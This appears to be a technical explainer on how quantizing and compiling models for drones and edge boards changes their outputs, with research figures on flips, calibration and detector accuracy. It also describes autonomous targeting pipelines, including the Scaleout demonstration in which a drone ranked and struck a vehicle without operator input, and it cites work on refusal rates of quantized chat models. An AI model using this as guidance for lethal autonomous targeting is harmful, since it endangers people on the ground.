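# How quantizing and compressing AI models for drones and edge devices changes their behavior

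## Why does a drone carry a compressed copy of the tested model?

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller or reduces the resources it needs to run. Developers compress a model when it has to work on a device with little memory and power, such as a phone, a security camera or a drone. Engineers call these edge devices because they sit at the edge of a network rather than in a data center. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes some of the numbers or whole parts of the model, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The file on the aircraft therefore differs from the one the developers trained and tested. In this report, the original model is the tested model at full size and full precision, and the fielded copy is the compressed and converted file that runs on the device.

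A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs on example data are correct. Inference is running the trained network on a new input, such as a camera frame. It doesn't change the weights, but the chip has to fetch them from memory and calculate with them for every frame, so the number of weights and their precision account for much of the time and energy inference takes. Training usually uses 32-bit or 16-bit floating point (FP32 and FP16), formats that can hold very large numbers and very small fractions. INT8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer, which allows 256 possible values, while a 4-bit format allows only 16.

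### Why the computing happens on board

Near a front line, a drone often can't send its pictures to a large computer elsewhere and wait for an answer, because the enemy can jam the radio link. Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jammers in Ukraine disrupt radio links so badly that drones veer off course or fall out of the sky, and many American drones have failed there. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that drones will have to fight where access to the internet and cloud computing is missing, weak or intermittent.

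Even a working link adds delay. In *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models for Deployment*, Rey, Bernardos and colleagues (2025) ran the same object detector on a Jetson, a palm-sized computer that Nvidia makes for robots, and on a cloud server in London that received its frames from Madrid. The server processed each frame in 7 milliseconds and the Jetson in 33, but communication added 341 milliseconds to the server's time, for a total of 348 milliseconds against the Jetson's 35. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 7 meters while waiting for the server and 0.7 meters while waiting for the Jetson. A nearer server would narrow the gap, as Rey and colleagues note, but the link could still be jammed.

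### What fits on the board

Memory is the easiest limit to work out. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A language model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The Jetson Orin Nano, an entry-level board, has 8 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version does not fit.

| Number of weights | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
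|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million (a small object detector) | 5.2 MB | 2.6 MB | 1.3 MB |
| 8 billion (a small language model) | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 50 GB |

These figures are minimums. A 4-bit file also has to store scale factors, which turn the sixteen values back into usable numbers. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights raises the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight, so the 8-billion-weight model takes 4.5 GB. The operating system, the camera frames and the network's intermediate results need memory too. The 8-bit version of that model is therefore unusable on the Orin Nano, because its weights alone would fill the memory, but the 4-bit version fits with a little room to spare.

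Small object detectors, by contrast, already fit in memory, and developers quantize them for speed and energy. *AeroEdge*, a detector for aerial pictures that a developer has posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes 10.6 MB at FP32 (about 2.6 million weights), so hundreds of copies would fit on the Orin Nano. On that board, Rey and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv8s at 27 frames per second at FP32 and 41 at INT8, while the energy per frame fell from 0.379 to 0.223 joules. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheaper board without a suitable graphics processor, the same detector ran at 7 frames per second at FP32, and when they connected that board to the full system, the delays made control of the drone unstable.

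A more capable chip draws more power, and it is also heavier and more expensive. The Orin Nano typically draws 7 to 15 watts, and the next board up, the Orin NX with 16 GB, draws 10 to 25. On a battery-powered drone, the higher draw shortens flying time. These demands are manageable on a large aircraft but not on a small drone that its owner expects to lose on its first mission, at least not at a reasonable price.

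### From the trained model to the aircraft

Rey and colleagues give a fairly complete account of how they prepared one model. They chose nano and small, the two smallest sizes in the YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once") family of object detectors, and trained both at FP32 on 6,000 indoor drone pictures of a wheeled robot that served as the target. Then they converted the trained networks to ONNX, an exchange format that many programs can read, and passed them to TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for its own graphics chips. TensorRT merges layers of the network, plans memory use and can lower the precision to FP16 or INT8. INT8 also requires range-setting, which means choosing the span of values that the 256 steps have to cover, usually with the help of sample pictures.

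They used neither pruning nor distillation. A team that prunes or distills a model normally starts from a larger trained network and trains again afterward to recover lost accuracy. The software that converts and compiles the model is called the toolchain, and several organizations may contribute to it.

| Step | What it changes | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of size | Number of layers and weights | The drone company, from sizes the model's developer offers |
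| Training | Values of the weights | The drone company, or a military unit with its own data |
| Pruning or distillation | Which weights exist, or the whole network | The drone company or a specialist supplier |
| Quantization | Bits per number | An engineer who may never have seen the training data |
| Conversion | File format, often the picture size | Whoever fits the model to the aircraft |
| Compilation | Grouping and order of the calculations | The same engineer, with the chip maker's compiler |

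The most thorough accuracy test usually comes straight after training, before most of these changes. Training software commonly scores the network on pictures held back from training, and people tend to keep citing that score afterward. Testing the compiled file takes extra work, but Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, tells developers to do it. Its course on TensorRT advises them to build the file on the graphics processor that will run it, try FP16 first, and convert to INT8 only if FP16 is too slow, using at least 500 pictures like those the camera will deliver. The course also tells them to check the accuracy of every compiled file. At FP16 it must stay within half a point of the original's, and for INT8 the developer sets a separate allowance.

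*AeroEdge* shows why the check is worth the trouble. Its developer lists a detection score, from 0 to 1, for the file at each step. The trained network scored 0.688 on pictures 960 pixels wide. The converted FP32 file, which takes pictures of 640 pixels, scored 0.569, and the INT8 file scored 0.523. Most of the loss came during the conversion, which many people would regard as mere packaging, before any rounding to 8 bits.

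Flight tests use the compressed copy that the drone carries, but a day of flying brings only a handful of encounters with a target, while a test set has thousands of pictures. As a result, most of the evidence about a drone's detector often comes from tests of the original, uncompressed model.

### The Scaleout demonstration

Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company of about twenty people founded by researchers from Uppsala University, describes one such system in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The aircraft is an Airolit S1 carrying a Jetson Orin Nano, which runs the YOLOv8 Nano detector compiled with TensorRT. The company flew it at −18 °C over snow and in heavy fog at Karlskoga, in south-central Sweden. The camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, and Scaleout set a limit of 30 milliseconds for processing each one. At roughly 20 meters per second, the drone travels 0.6 meters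 in that time, and the delay adds to the error in the target's estimated position.

For each frame, the detector outputs an object class, a box around the object, a confidence score and a time. The next program calculates the distance. It stores the real dimensions of each class of vehicle, and in a simple camera model the distance equals the focal length times the vehicle's real width, divided by its width in the picture. A box that is 5 percent too narrow therefore makes the calculated distance about 5 percent too long, and a wrong label makes the program use the wrong dimensions. The program averages over successive frames to steady the result. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent for single frames and a final position within 1 to 2 meters of the true one.

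A scoring formula then ranks the targets, and the drone heads for the highest-ranked one. If that vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps searching. When the detector finds it again with a confidence above a set threshold, a control loop takes over and corrects the course 30 to 50 times a second. All of this ran on the one small board, and no operator took part in the pursuit.

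People were still involved in the January 2026 test. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn. A Ukrainian summary of the same report, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), adds that people set the mission and pressed the start button, that a pilot stood by but did not have to step in, and that the data link stayed up throughout. The drone ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive charge on it.

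Scaleout's article doesn't give the detector's number format or compare the trained network with the TensorRT version. The company's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, has a few lines of sample code that compile a model for the Jetson Orin at INT8. That model recognizes speech, so the sample shows what Scaleout's software offers but isn't evidence of what flew at Karlskoga.

Rey and colleagues tested the same detector on the same type of board, and in their full system it took 28.8 milliseconds per frame at FP32, 23.8 at FP16 and 20.5 at INT8. All three would meet Scaleout's 30-millisecond limit, so the limit doesn't settle the matter either. On a strict version of the usual detection score, accuracy was 0.842 at FP32, 0.844 at FP16 and 0.719 at INT8. Their pictures showed a toy-sized robot in a furnished room, so the figures don't transfer to trucks in snow, but they do show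 that the missing detail could matter a good deal.

A drone's model also doesn't stay the same for long. Scaleout's platform lets ground stations retrain the detector on data from their own drones, merges the results and sends the new version to the aircraft automatically. If the drones run compiled files, each new version has to be compiled, and any comparison with the original has to be repeated. According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), the platform records every model version with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its code package. These records help trace which version ran on which drone, but they can't show whether a compiled detector gives the same answers as the network it was compiled from.

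### What drones carry now

GovAI's researchers conclude that the small models that run fast enough on a drone can't handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires, while the large general-purpose models that might handle them are too slow and need too much memory. They expect armies to use both, with more sophisticated autonomy appearing first on computers outside the drone and on a few large, expensive aircraft. They estimate that, if present trends hold, systems as capable as today's best AI will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. This estimate assumes that smaller models will catch up with today's large ones, and it covers only whether the systems fit on the hardware. The researchers say that speed and performance on actual drone tasks would also have to improve.

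Some developers are already trying the mixture. TechSpot reported on a demonstration in California in which the startup Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion weights to plan an attack, and models with around 10 billion weights on a ground vehicle and on the drone that carried out the attack. A 10-billion-weight model needs 20 GB at 16 bits, which is more than either Orin board above can hold, but only 5 GB at 4 bits. TechSpot doesn't report which format or board Scout AI used.

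Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely fielded chips for this purpose, according to GovAI, and Russia uses them too. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Kateryna Bondar judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who dismantled captured V2Us found a computer able to run perception software but no parts for an operator's radio link. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the computer was a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board. Investigators have since found Jetson Orins, again without antennas, in wrecks of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. The module was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code that sets which objects to attack. DroneXL doesn't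 mention number formats or compression, and there is no evidence that compression contributed to the three deaths.

### What compression may change

The output is the most obvious thing that may change. The copy may miss a vehicle that the original found, or mistake a truck for a radar. An input on which the two models give different answers is called a flip, whichever model is right. Flips can leave overall accuracy unchanged. If the copy gets ten pictures wrong that the original got right, and ten others right that the original got wrong, accuracy is the same even though twenty answers have changed.

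The compressed copy may also give the same answer as the tested model but with a different confidence. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 percent of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Even when every label stays the same, a change in confidence can move a detection above or below a threshold in software like Scaleout's.

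Safety behavior is whether the system keeps to its limits. For a language model, one measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful or forbidden requests it declines. For a model that steers, it is whether the aircraft stays within the speeds and areas its designers allowed. A plain object detector has no such limits of its own, because they are built into the surrounding programs, which act on whatever labels and scores the deployed copy produces.

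## How does compression change what a network computes?

Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid, which usually introduces a small error. These errors pass through the network's layers and change the scores from which the program picks its answer. Usually the same answer still scores highest, but sometimes a different one does. Pruning and distillation also alter the scores, but by changing the network itself.

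### From a weight to an integer and back

The conversion software starts with a range, the smallest and largest values that the integers have to cover. With b bits there are 2^b integers and so 2^b − 1 steps between them:

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

It then divides each weight w by the step and rounds the result to the nearest integer. If that integer lies outside the available ones, the software clips it, which means that it takes the nearest one available. The file stores only this integer, q, and one copy of the step for many weights. To use the weight, the chip multiplies back:

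q = clip(round(w / step))

w′ = q × step

For weights between −1 and 1, the step is 2/255, or about 0.008, at 8 bits and 2/15, or about 0.13, at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the software divides a weight of 0.30 by 0.133 to get 2.25, rounds that to 2, and later multiplies by the step to get 0.267. A weight of exactly 1 gives 7.5, which rounds to 8, but 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so the software clips it to 7 and the weight becomes 0.93. For weights between −1 and 1, the error is never more than half a step. If a range isn't centered on zero, the software also stores an offset so that it doesn't waste integers on values that never occur.

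A network multiplies hundreds or thousands of weights by their inputs and adds up the products, so the weights' rounding errors partly cancel. If b-bit weights are spread evenly over their range and their errors are independent, the typical error of a sum is 1/(2^b − 1) of the sum's typical size, or 0.4 percent at 8 bits and 7 percent at 4 bits. Real weights cluster near zero while the few largest ones set the range, so the true figure is higher. The next layer takes the slightly wrong sum as its input and adds more errors.

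### Outliers and range-setting

If one weight is 10 and all the others still lie between −1 and 1, a range centered on zero has to run from −10 to 10, and every step becomes ten times as large.

| Range | Bits | Step | 0.30 comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.298 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| −10 to 10 | 8 | 0.078 | 0.314 |
| −10 to 10 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |

The outlier does modest harm at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it destroys most of the information, because rounding turns every weight between −0.67 and 0.67 into zero and every other ordinary weight into 1.33 or −1.33.

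The engineer could instead keep the range at −1 to 1 and clip the outlier. The ordinary weights are then still rounded finely, but the 10 becomes 0.93, and the network may depend heavily on that one weight. Choosing a range is therefore a compromise between rounding error in the ordinary weights and clipping error in the outliers. Tools typically try several ranges and keep the one with the smallest total error, or they ignore a small fraction of the most extreme values when setting the range.

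### Weights, activations and the number of scales

Weights stay fixed after training, so the software can read their range directly. Activations, the network's intermediate results, change with each input. To set their range in advance, the engineer runs sample inputs through the network and records the values, which is why TensorRT needs sample pictures for INT8. If the samples leave out a kind of scene that the drone later meets, some activations may fall outside the range, and the chip will clip them. Alternatively, the software can measure the range for each input while the network runs, but this takes time.

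Rounding only the weights saves memory. Rounding the activations too adds a second source of error, but it lets the chip calculate with integers, which provides much of the gain in speed. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means both have 8 bits.

Rounding a network's activations can change its answers much more than rounding its weights. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a network with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. They compared 1,494 answers with those of the FP32 original. When they rounded only the weights to 8 bits, 7 answers changed. When they rounded the activations to 8 bits as well, 450 changed and accuracy fell from 87.3 to 67.5 percent. Most of these changes came from one type of layer, and leaving it at FP32 reduced the number of changed answers to 44. They suspect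 that outliers among the activations entering that layer were the cause, but they didn't inspect those activations.

The number of step sizes, or scales, matters too. The software can use one scale for a whole table of weights (a tensor), one for each channel (the weights that feed a single output), or one for each small group of weights. With smaller groups, an outlier spoils the grid for fewer of its neighbors. Khan and Tiwari's results for Laya with 4-bit weights show how much this can matter:

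| Scales | Answers changed | Accuracy | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per tensor | 76% | 25.3% | 313 MiB |
| One per channel | 9.6% | 85.2% | 313 MiB |
| One per group of 32 | 5.5% | 85.8% | 333 MiB |

All three are 4-bit copies of the same network and nearly the same size, so a supplier who gives only the bit width leaves out the most important information.

### Rounding after training or during it

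The methods described so far round a network after it has been trained. In quantization-aware training, the software simulates the rounding in every calculation during training, so the network learns weights that still work when rounded. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the software can't calculate from the rounded value which way to adjust the weight. It therefore calculates the adjustments as if the rounding weren't there.

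Training with simulated rounding often recovers accuracy at low bit widths. It also moves the weights away from their original values, so the compressed model may match the original's accuracy while giving different answers. How far the weights move seems to depend on the bit width. *ParetoQ*, a comparison of language models at 1 to 4 bits, found that models fine-tuned at 3 bits or more stay close to the original's distributions, but models at 2 bits or fewer do not.

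Rounding after training takes less computation and is more common. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) lists GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats as the mainstream choices for running language models locally. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. AWQ uses sample text to find the channels that matter most and scales them up before rounding, so that they lose less precision. GGUF is the file format of the program llama.cpp. Its common variants store weights in small blocks, each with its own scale, and can give sensitive parts of the network more bits.

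None of these methods is reliable enough to use without checking the compressed model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made AWQ and GPTQ copies of two small chat models, all at 4.5 bits per weight. Three of the four worked, but the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B was so badly broken that Kaya excluded it from the study. Giving some of its layers 6 bits didn't repair it.

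### When an error changes the answer

A classifier's last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the program takes the highest. Suppose the original model gives a picture 2.10 for truck and 2.04 for tank, a gap of 0.06. In the copy, rounding lowers the truck's score by 0.03 and raises the tank's by 0.05. The scores are now 2.07 and 2.09, so the answer has flipped to tank. If rounding had raised both scores by 0.05, truck would still lead by 0.06. Only the difference between the two errors matters, and it has to be larger than the original gap. With s₁ and s₂ for the scores of the leader and the runner-up, and e₁ and e₂ for their errors, the answer flips when

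e₂ − e₁ > s₁ − s₂

If there are more than two options, a third can overtake both. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) applies the same condition to language models, which choose each fragment of text from many thousands of candidates.

The same errors would not change the network's answer for a picture with scores of 5.10 and 2.04. If there are only two options, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities converts 2.10 and 2.04 into 51.5 and 48.5 percent, so the original network was close to guessing. Its guess may have been wrong, in which case a flip would correct it.

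### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal behavior

A compressed model can have the same accuracy as the original and still give different answers. If compression turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 30 others from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged even though 60 answers have flipped. Accuracy also doesn't reflect cases where both models are wrong in different ways, such as when the original labels a bus a truck and the compressed model labels it a tank.

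Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, established flips as a measure for compressed language models. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights and compared each copy with its 16-bit original on seven sets of test questions. Accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 2 percent, but as many as 13.6 percent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their results for two Llama 2 models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, are typical:

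| Scheme | 7B: accuracy change (points) | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change (points) | 70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights only (GPTQ) | +0.08 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (bitsandbytes) | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | −2.36 | 13.6% | −0.24 | 3.7% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | −0.58 | 8.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | −0.62 | 7.5% | −0.76 | 4.1% |
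| 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −1.51 | 10.7% | −0.78 | 5.7% |

With 8-bit compression, the share of the 7-billion-weight model's answers that changed ranged from 0.6 to 13.6 percent. These figures understate the change because Dutta and colleagues didn't count switches from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the count on MMLU by about 40 percent.

Compression turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the two effects nearly cancel. This is surprising because there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of landing on the right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's two leading options. In the 70-billion-weight model, this gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so the wrong answers were easier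 to change. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model got about 632 right. The bitsandbytes 4-bit copy changed 32 of those answers (5 percent) and 49 of the 368 wrong ones (13 percent). About half of those 49 became right, so the net loss was about 8 correct answers, although 81 answers changed.

Changes accumulate in longer tasks because each step builds on the one before. On grade-school math problems, the 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight chat model scored slightly higher than the original (44.2 versus 43.3 percent), though 18 percent of its answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues call flips a warning that may or may not show up as worse performance, and they accept that measuring accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the test.

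A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that compression has changed a model's decisions, but many decisions can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested compressed reward models, which score replies so that another program can choose the better one. One 4-bit copy was 88.38 percent accurate, against the original's 88.41, although 119 of its 2,985 decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The changes don't always balance this closely. In a smaller model compressed with a cruder method, 258 decisions got worse and only 110 got better, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

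### How often answers change

Some of a compressed model's decisions change for reasons other than rounding. The compressed copy often runs on different software from the original, and even adding numbers in a different order can change a close decision. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects separately from rounding on 2,400 decisions by two models with 9 and 27 billion weights. Software changes, restarts and similar changes altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of the decisions. Rounding to 8 bits in one GGUF format altered about 1 percent, hardly more than those changes did. Two 4-bit formats altered 3.5 to 5.8 percent, so at 4 bits the rounding itself is clearly responsible.

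Compression seems to affect small models more than large ones. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding changed 7 to 12 percent of the decisions of a reward model with 0.6 billion weights, but less than 2 percent in a model of the same family with 8 billion. The small model had more close calls, which also arise when a model chooses among many candidates. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 replies to a math problem, the compressed copies picked a different reply from the original in 15 to 66 percent of cases. Most of these replies reached the same final answer as the original's pick, so the answer changed in only 3 to 10 percent of cases.

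The effect of compression on unfamiliar inputs matters even more for a drone. Khan and Tiwari's best 4-bit copy of Laya changed 4.3 percent of the answers on questions like those Laya had learned from. On 800 public exam questions very unlike its training data, it changed 21.4 percent. The median log-probability gap between the two leading options was 5.7 on the familiar questions and 0.7 on the exam questions. Accuracy on the exam questions fell by only half a point, because 52 of the 171 changed answers went from right to wrong and 48 went from wrong to right. The other 71 were wrong both times. This is an extreme case, since Laya was only a little better than chance on these questions. Still, test pictures tend to resemble training pictures more than a battlefield does, so a flip rate measured on them is probably too low.

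The evidence above comes from language models, but *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports similar evidence for image classifiers. On one benchmark, the classifier gave every test image the same label after 8-bit rounding, but the boundary at which it switches from one label to another had moved. On a scale from 0 for identical boundaries to 1 for no overlap, the change was 0.43. No test image lay between the old boundary and the new one, but a new image could. At 4 bits the change was 0.97, so the boundaries hardly overlapped, yet accuracy was still 97.3 percent. How such changes affect finding vehicles from the air depends on how detectors fail.

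Overall scores can hide changes in individual responses. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen examined 50 quantized models and found that up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026) propose counting how many questions the original model and its compressed copy both get right, which shows when the two have similar accuracy but answer different questions correctly.

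### Random noise or smaller gaps?

Researchers disagree about how rounding affects the gap between a model's top choice and the runner-up. The simplest account treats rounding as random noise that widens the gap as often as it narrows it. Dutta and colleagues thought this was a good analogy, and Felicio later found support for it in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. Among close decisions, 50.4 percent of the shifts went toward the runner-up.

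Shewale and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a decision with gap m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap equal to σ gives a 16 percent chance of a flip, and a gap of twice σ gives 2 percent. In their reward models, at least 89 percent of flips occurred at gaps smaller than twice σ. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and method, so its estimates there were cautious. But it badly underestimated the flips for one chat model used as a judge, predicting 24 percent when the true figure was 38 percent.

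*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) finds, according to Kaya's summary, that quantization shrinks the gaps instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Khan and Tiwari report that the gap after quantization, m′, is roughly c × m + b, where m is the original gap and c is usually below 1, and that this line predicts how often decisions flip in 16 language models.

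Shrinkage alone can't flip an answer, because a positive gap multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. Only a negative b or added noise can push the gap below zero. But shrinkage would lower the copy's confidence in nearly every answer, which would affect software with a fixed confidence threshold even if no answers flipped. Noise centered on zero, by contrast, would leave the average gap unchanged.

*HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit attention calculations in language models, provides some direct evidence of shrinkage. Even on questions that every version answered correctly, direct 4-bit rounding narrowed the gap between the two leading scores. Khan and Tiwari, however, tested Wu and colleagues' line on Laya and found that the slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while the intercept b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits and the scatter around the line grew. Every gap therefore lost about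 the same amount, whatever its size. For the 4-bit copy with groups of 32, b was −0.43 and the scatter 1.30, so a gap of 1 would flip about one time in three, compared with one in five from the scatter alone. Random noise could explain part of this loss, because when several options compete with the leader, the strongest rival in the copy is often the one that the noise raised most.

The choice between the two accounts may not matter much for counting flips. Shewale and colleagues confirmed that gaps shrink in some of their models, but accounting for the shrinkage didn't improve their predictions on new data. In both accounts, flips occur mostly where the original model's gap was small. Khan and Tiwari found that ranking answers by this gap alone, smallest first, put flipped answers above unflipped ones 91 percent of the time in the 4-bit copy.

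Calling rounding errors "noise" is also misleading because they aren't random. A compressed model makes the same error every time it receives the same input. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so an input that causes large errors with one method tends to cause them with others. The exact pattern of the errors can matter as well. In Kaya's experiments on refusal, shuffled errors of the same size did not reproduce the effect of the real ones. A drone sees the same vehicle in many similar frames, and if rounding causes the compressed model to get one frame wrong, it may well get the next ones wrong too. Averaging over frames would reduce these repeated errors much less than it reduces random ones.

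## Does a compressed detector still find the same targets?

A compressed detector usually still finds most of the same targets. Storing its numbers at 16 bits instead of 32 barely changes its results. An 8-bit copy typically loses a few points of accuracy, and the best copies lose less than one. But 8-bit rounding can halve a detector's accuracy or stop it from detecting anything, often without an error message. Almost all of the evidence comes from civilian detectors of fruit, household waste, pedestrians and everyday objects, so it shows how compressed detectors can fail but not how often a weapon's detector would.

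### Boxes, classes and scores

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare the boxes with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU reaches a set threshold, often 0.5.

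This rule is much stricter for small objects. If a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high sits 2 pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the true box is 0.90. For a box 4 pixels wide and 10 high, the same error gives an IoU of 0.33, and the detection counts as wrong.

The usual score is average precision (AP). Suppose the test pictures contain four trucks and the detector outputs five boxes. The tester sorts the boxes by confidence, highest first, and finds that boxes 1, 2 and 4 are correct. At each correct box, the tester notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The truck the detector missed counts as 0. AP is the average of these four values, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes, and its strict version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. One point here means 0.01.

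Like accuracy, AP can hide flips. It also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so if compression halved every score, AP would stay the same, but a drone that ignores detections below 0.5 would lose many of its targets. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for a camera on a recycling bin. Its mAP includes detections with confidence as low as 0.001, while the bin would act only on those above a fixed threshold, which the paper sets at 0.25 in its tests.

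### When little changes

Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, trained a small detector, YOLO26s, separately on pictures of each of four fruits and ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, which is closely related to the board in Scaleout's drone. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using a desktop graphics card. Both teams compiled their detectors with TensorRT and rounded them after training. The table gives strict mAP.

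| Detector | Pictures | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s | Mangoes | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| YOLO26s | Blueberries | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.636 |
| YOLO26s | Strawberries | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.825 |
| YOLO26s | Apples | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.472 |
| YOLO12 nano | Everyday photographs | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.333 |
| YOLO12 extra-large | Everyday photographs | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.520 |

FP16 lowered the detectors' scores by at most half a point, and most of that loss came from compiling with TensorRT rather than from rounding to FP16. When Dimitrovski and colleagues compiled their detectors with TensorRT at FP32, the scores already fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Going from there to FP16 changed the score by no more than about 0.1 point, and sometimes raised it.

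Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, compared the boxes a detector drew at FP32 and at FP16 on a Jetson Orin Nano, using 50 greenhouse pictures of seven cucumbers. Both versions found the cucumber in every picture. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.990 with each other and a minimum of 0.946, and the centers moved by 0.69 pixels on average. This is stronger evidence that the versions found the same targets than similar mAP figures would be, because two versions can have similar mAP while finding different objects. The test was easy, though, because a single cucumber filled much of each picture.

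Converting a model to FP16 can reduce its accuracy. *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* (2025) describes a network that recognizes disasters in drone pictures. The network lost about 1.9 percent of its accuracy at FP16 on one of three datasets, and its INT8 accuracy stayed within 0.3 percent of its FP16 accuracy on all three.

The fruit detectors lost 2 to 4 points when quantized to INT8. In Karimov and colleagues' test, the nano and small versions lost 7.2 and 6.5 points, while the three larger versions lost between 2.7 and 3.7. Drones tend to carry the smaller versions. Rey and colleagues also used a small detector, which lost 12 points.

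Other models lost little accuracy at INT8. An aerial person detector described below lost only 0.8 points after its developers trained it with simulated rounding. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) tests a network that combines radar and optical images taken from above. Its classification score was 0.5494 at both FP32 and FP16 and 0.5500 at INT8, a difference well within the variation between training runs. *Lightweight Object Detection Using Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Emergency Response in Aerial Imagery* (2025) reports that quantizing a detector to INT8 shrank it from 22.5 to 6.4 MB and preserved its high accuracy, but leaves tests on the intended hardware to a later paper.

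There is often little reason to go below FP16. On the Jetson, Dimitrovski and colleagues' INT8 detectors used 12 to 14 percent less energy than the FP16 ones but were no faster, and the team chose FP16 for its video system. In Karimov and colleagues' measurements, FP16 was faster than INT8 at all five model sizes, although they write that INT8 gave the greatest gain in speed. The nano model took 3.8 milliseconds per image at FP32, 2.2 at FP16 and 2.6 at INT8.

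### The wrong range

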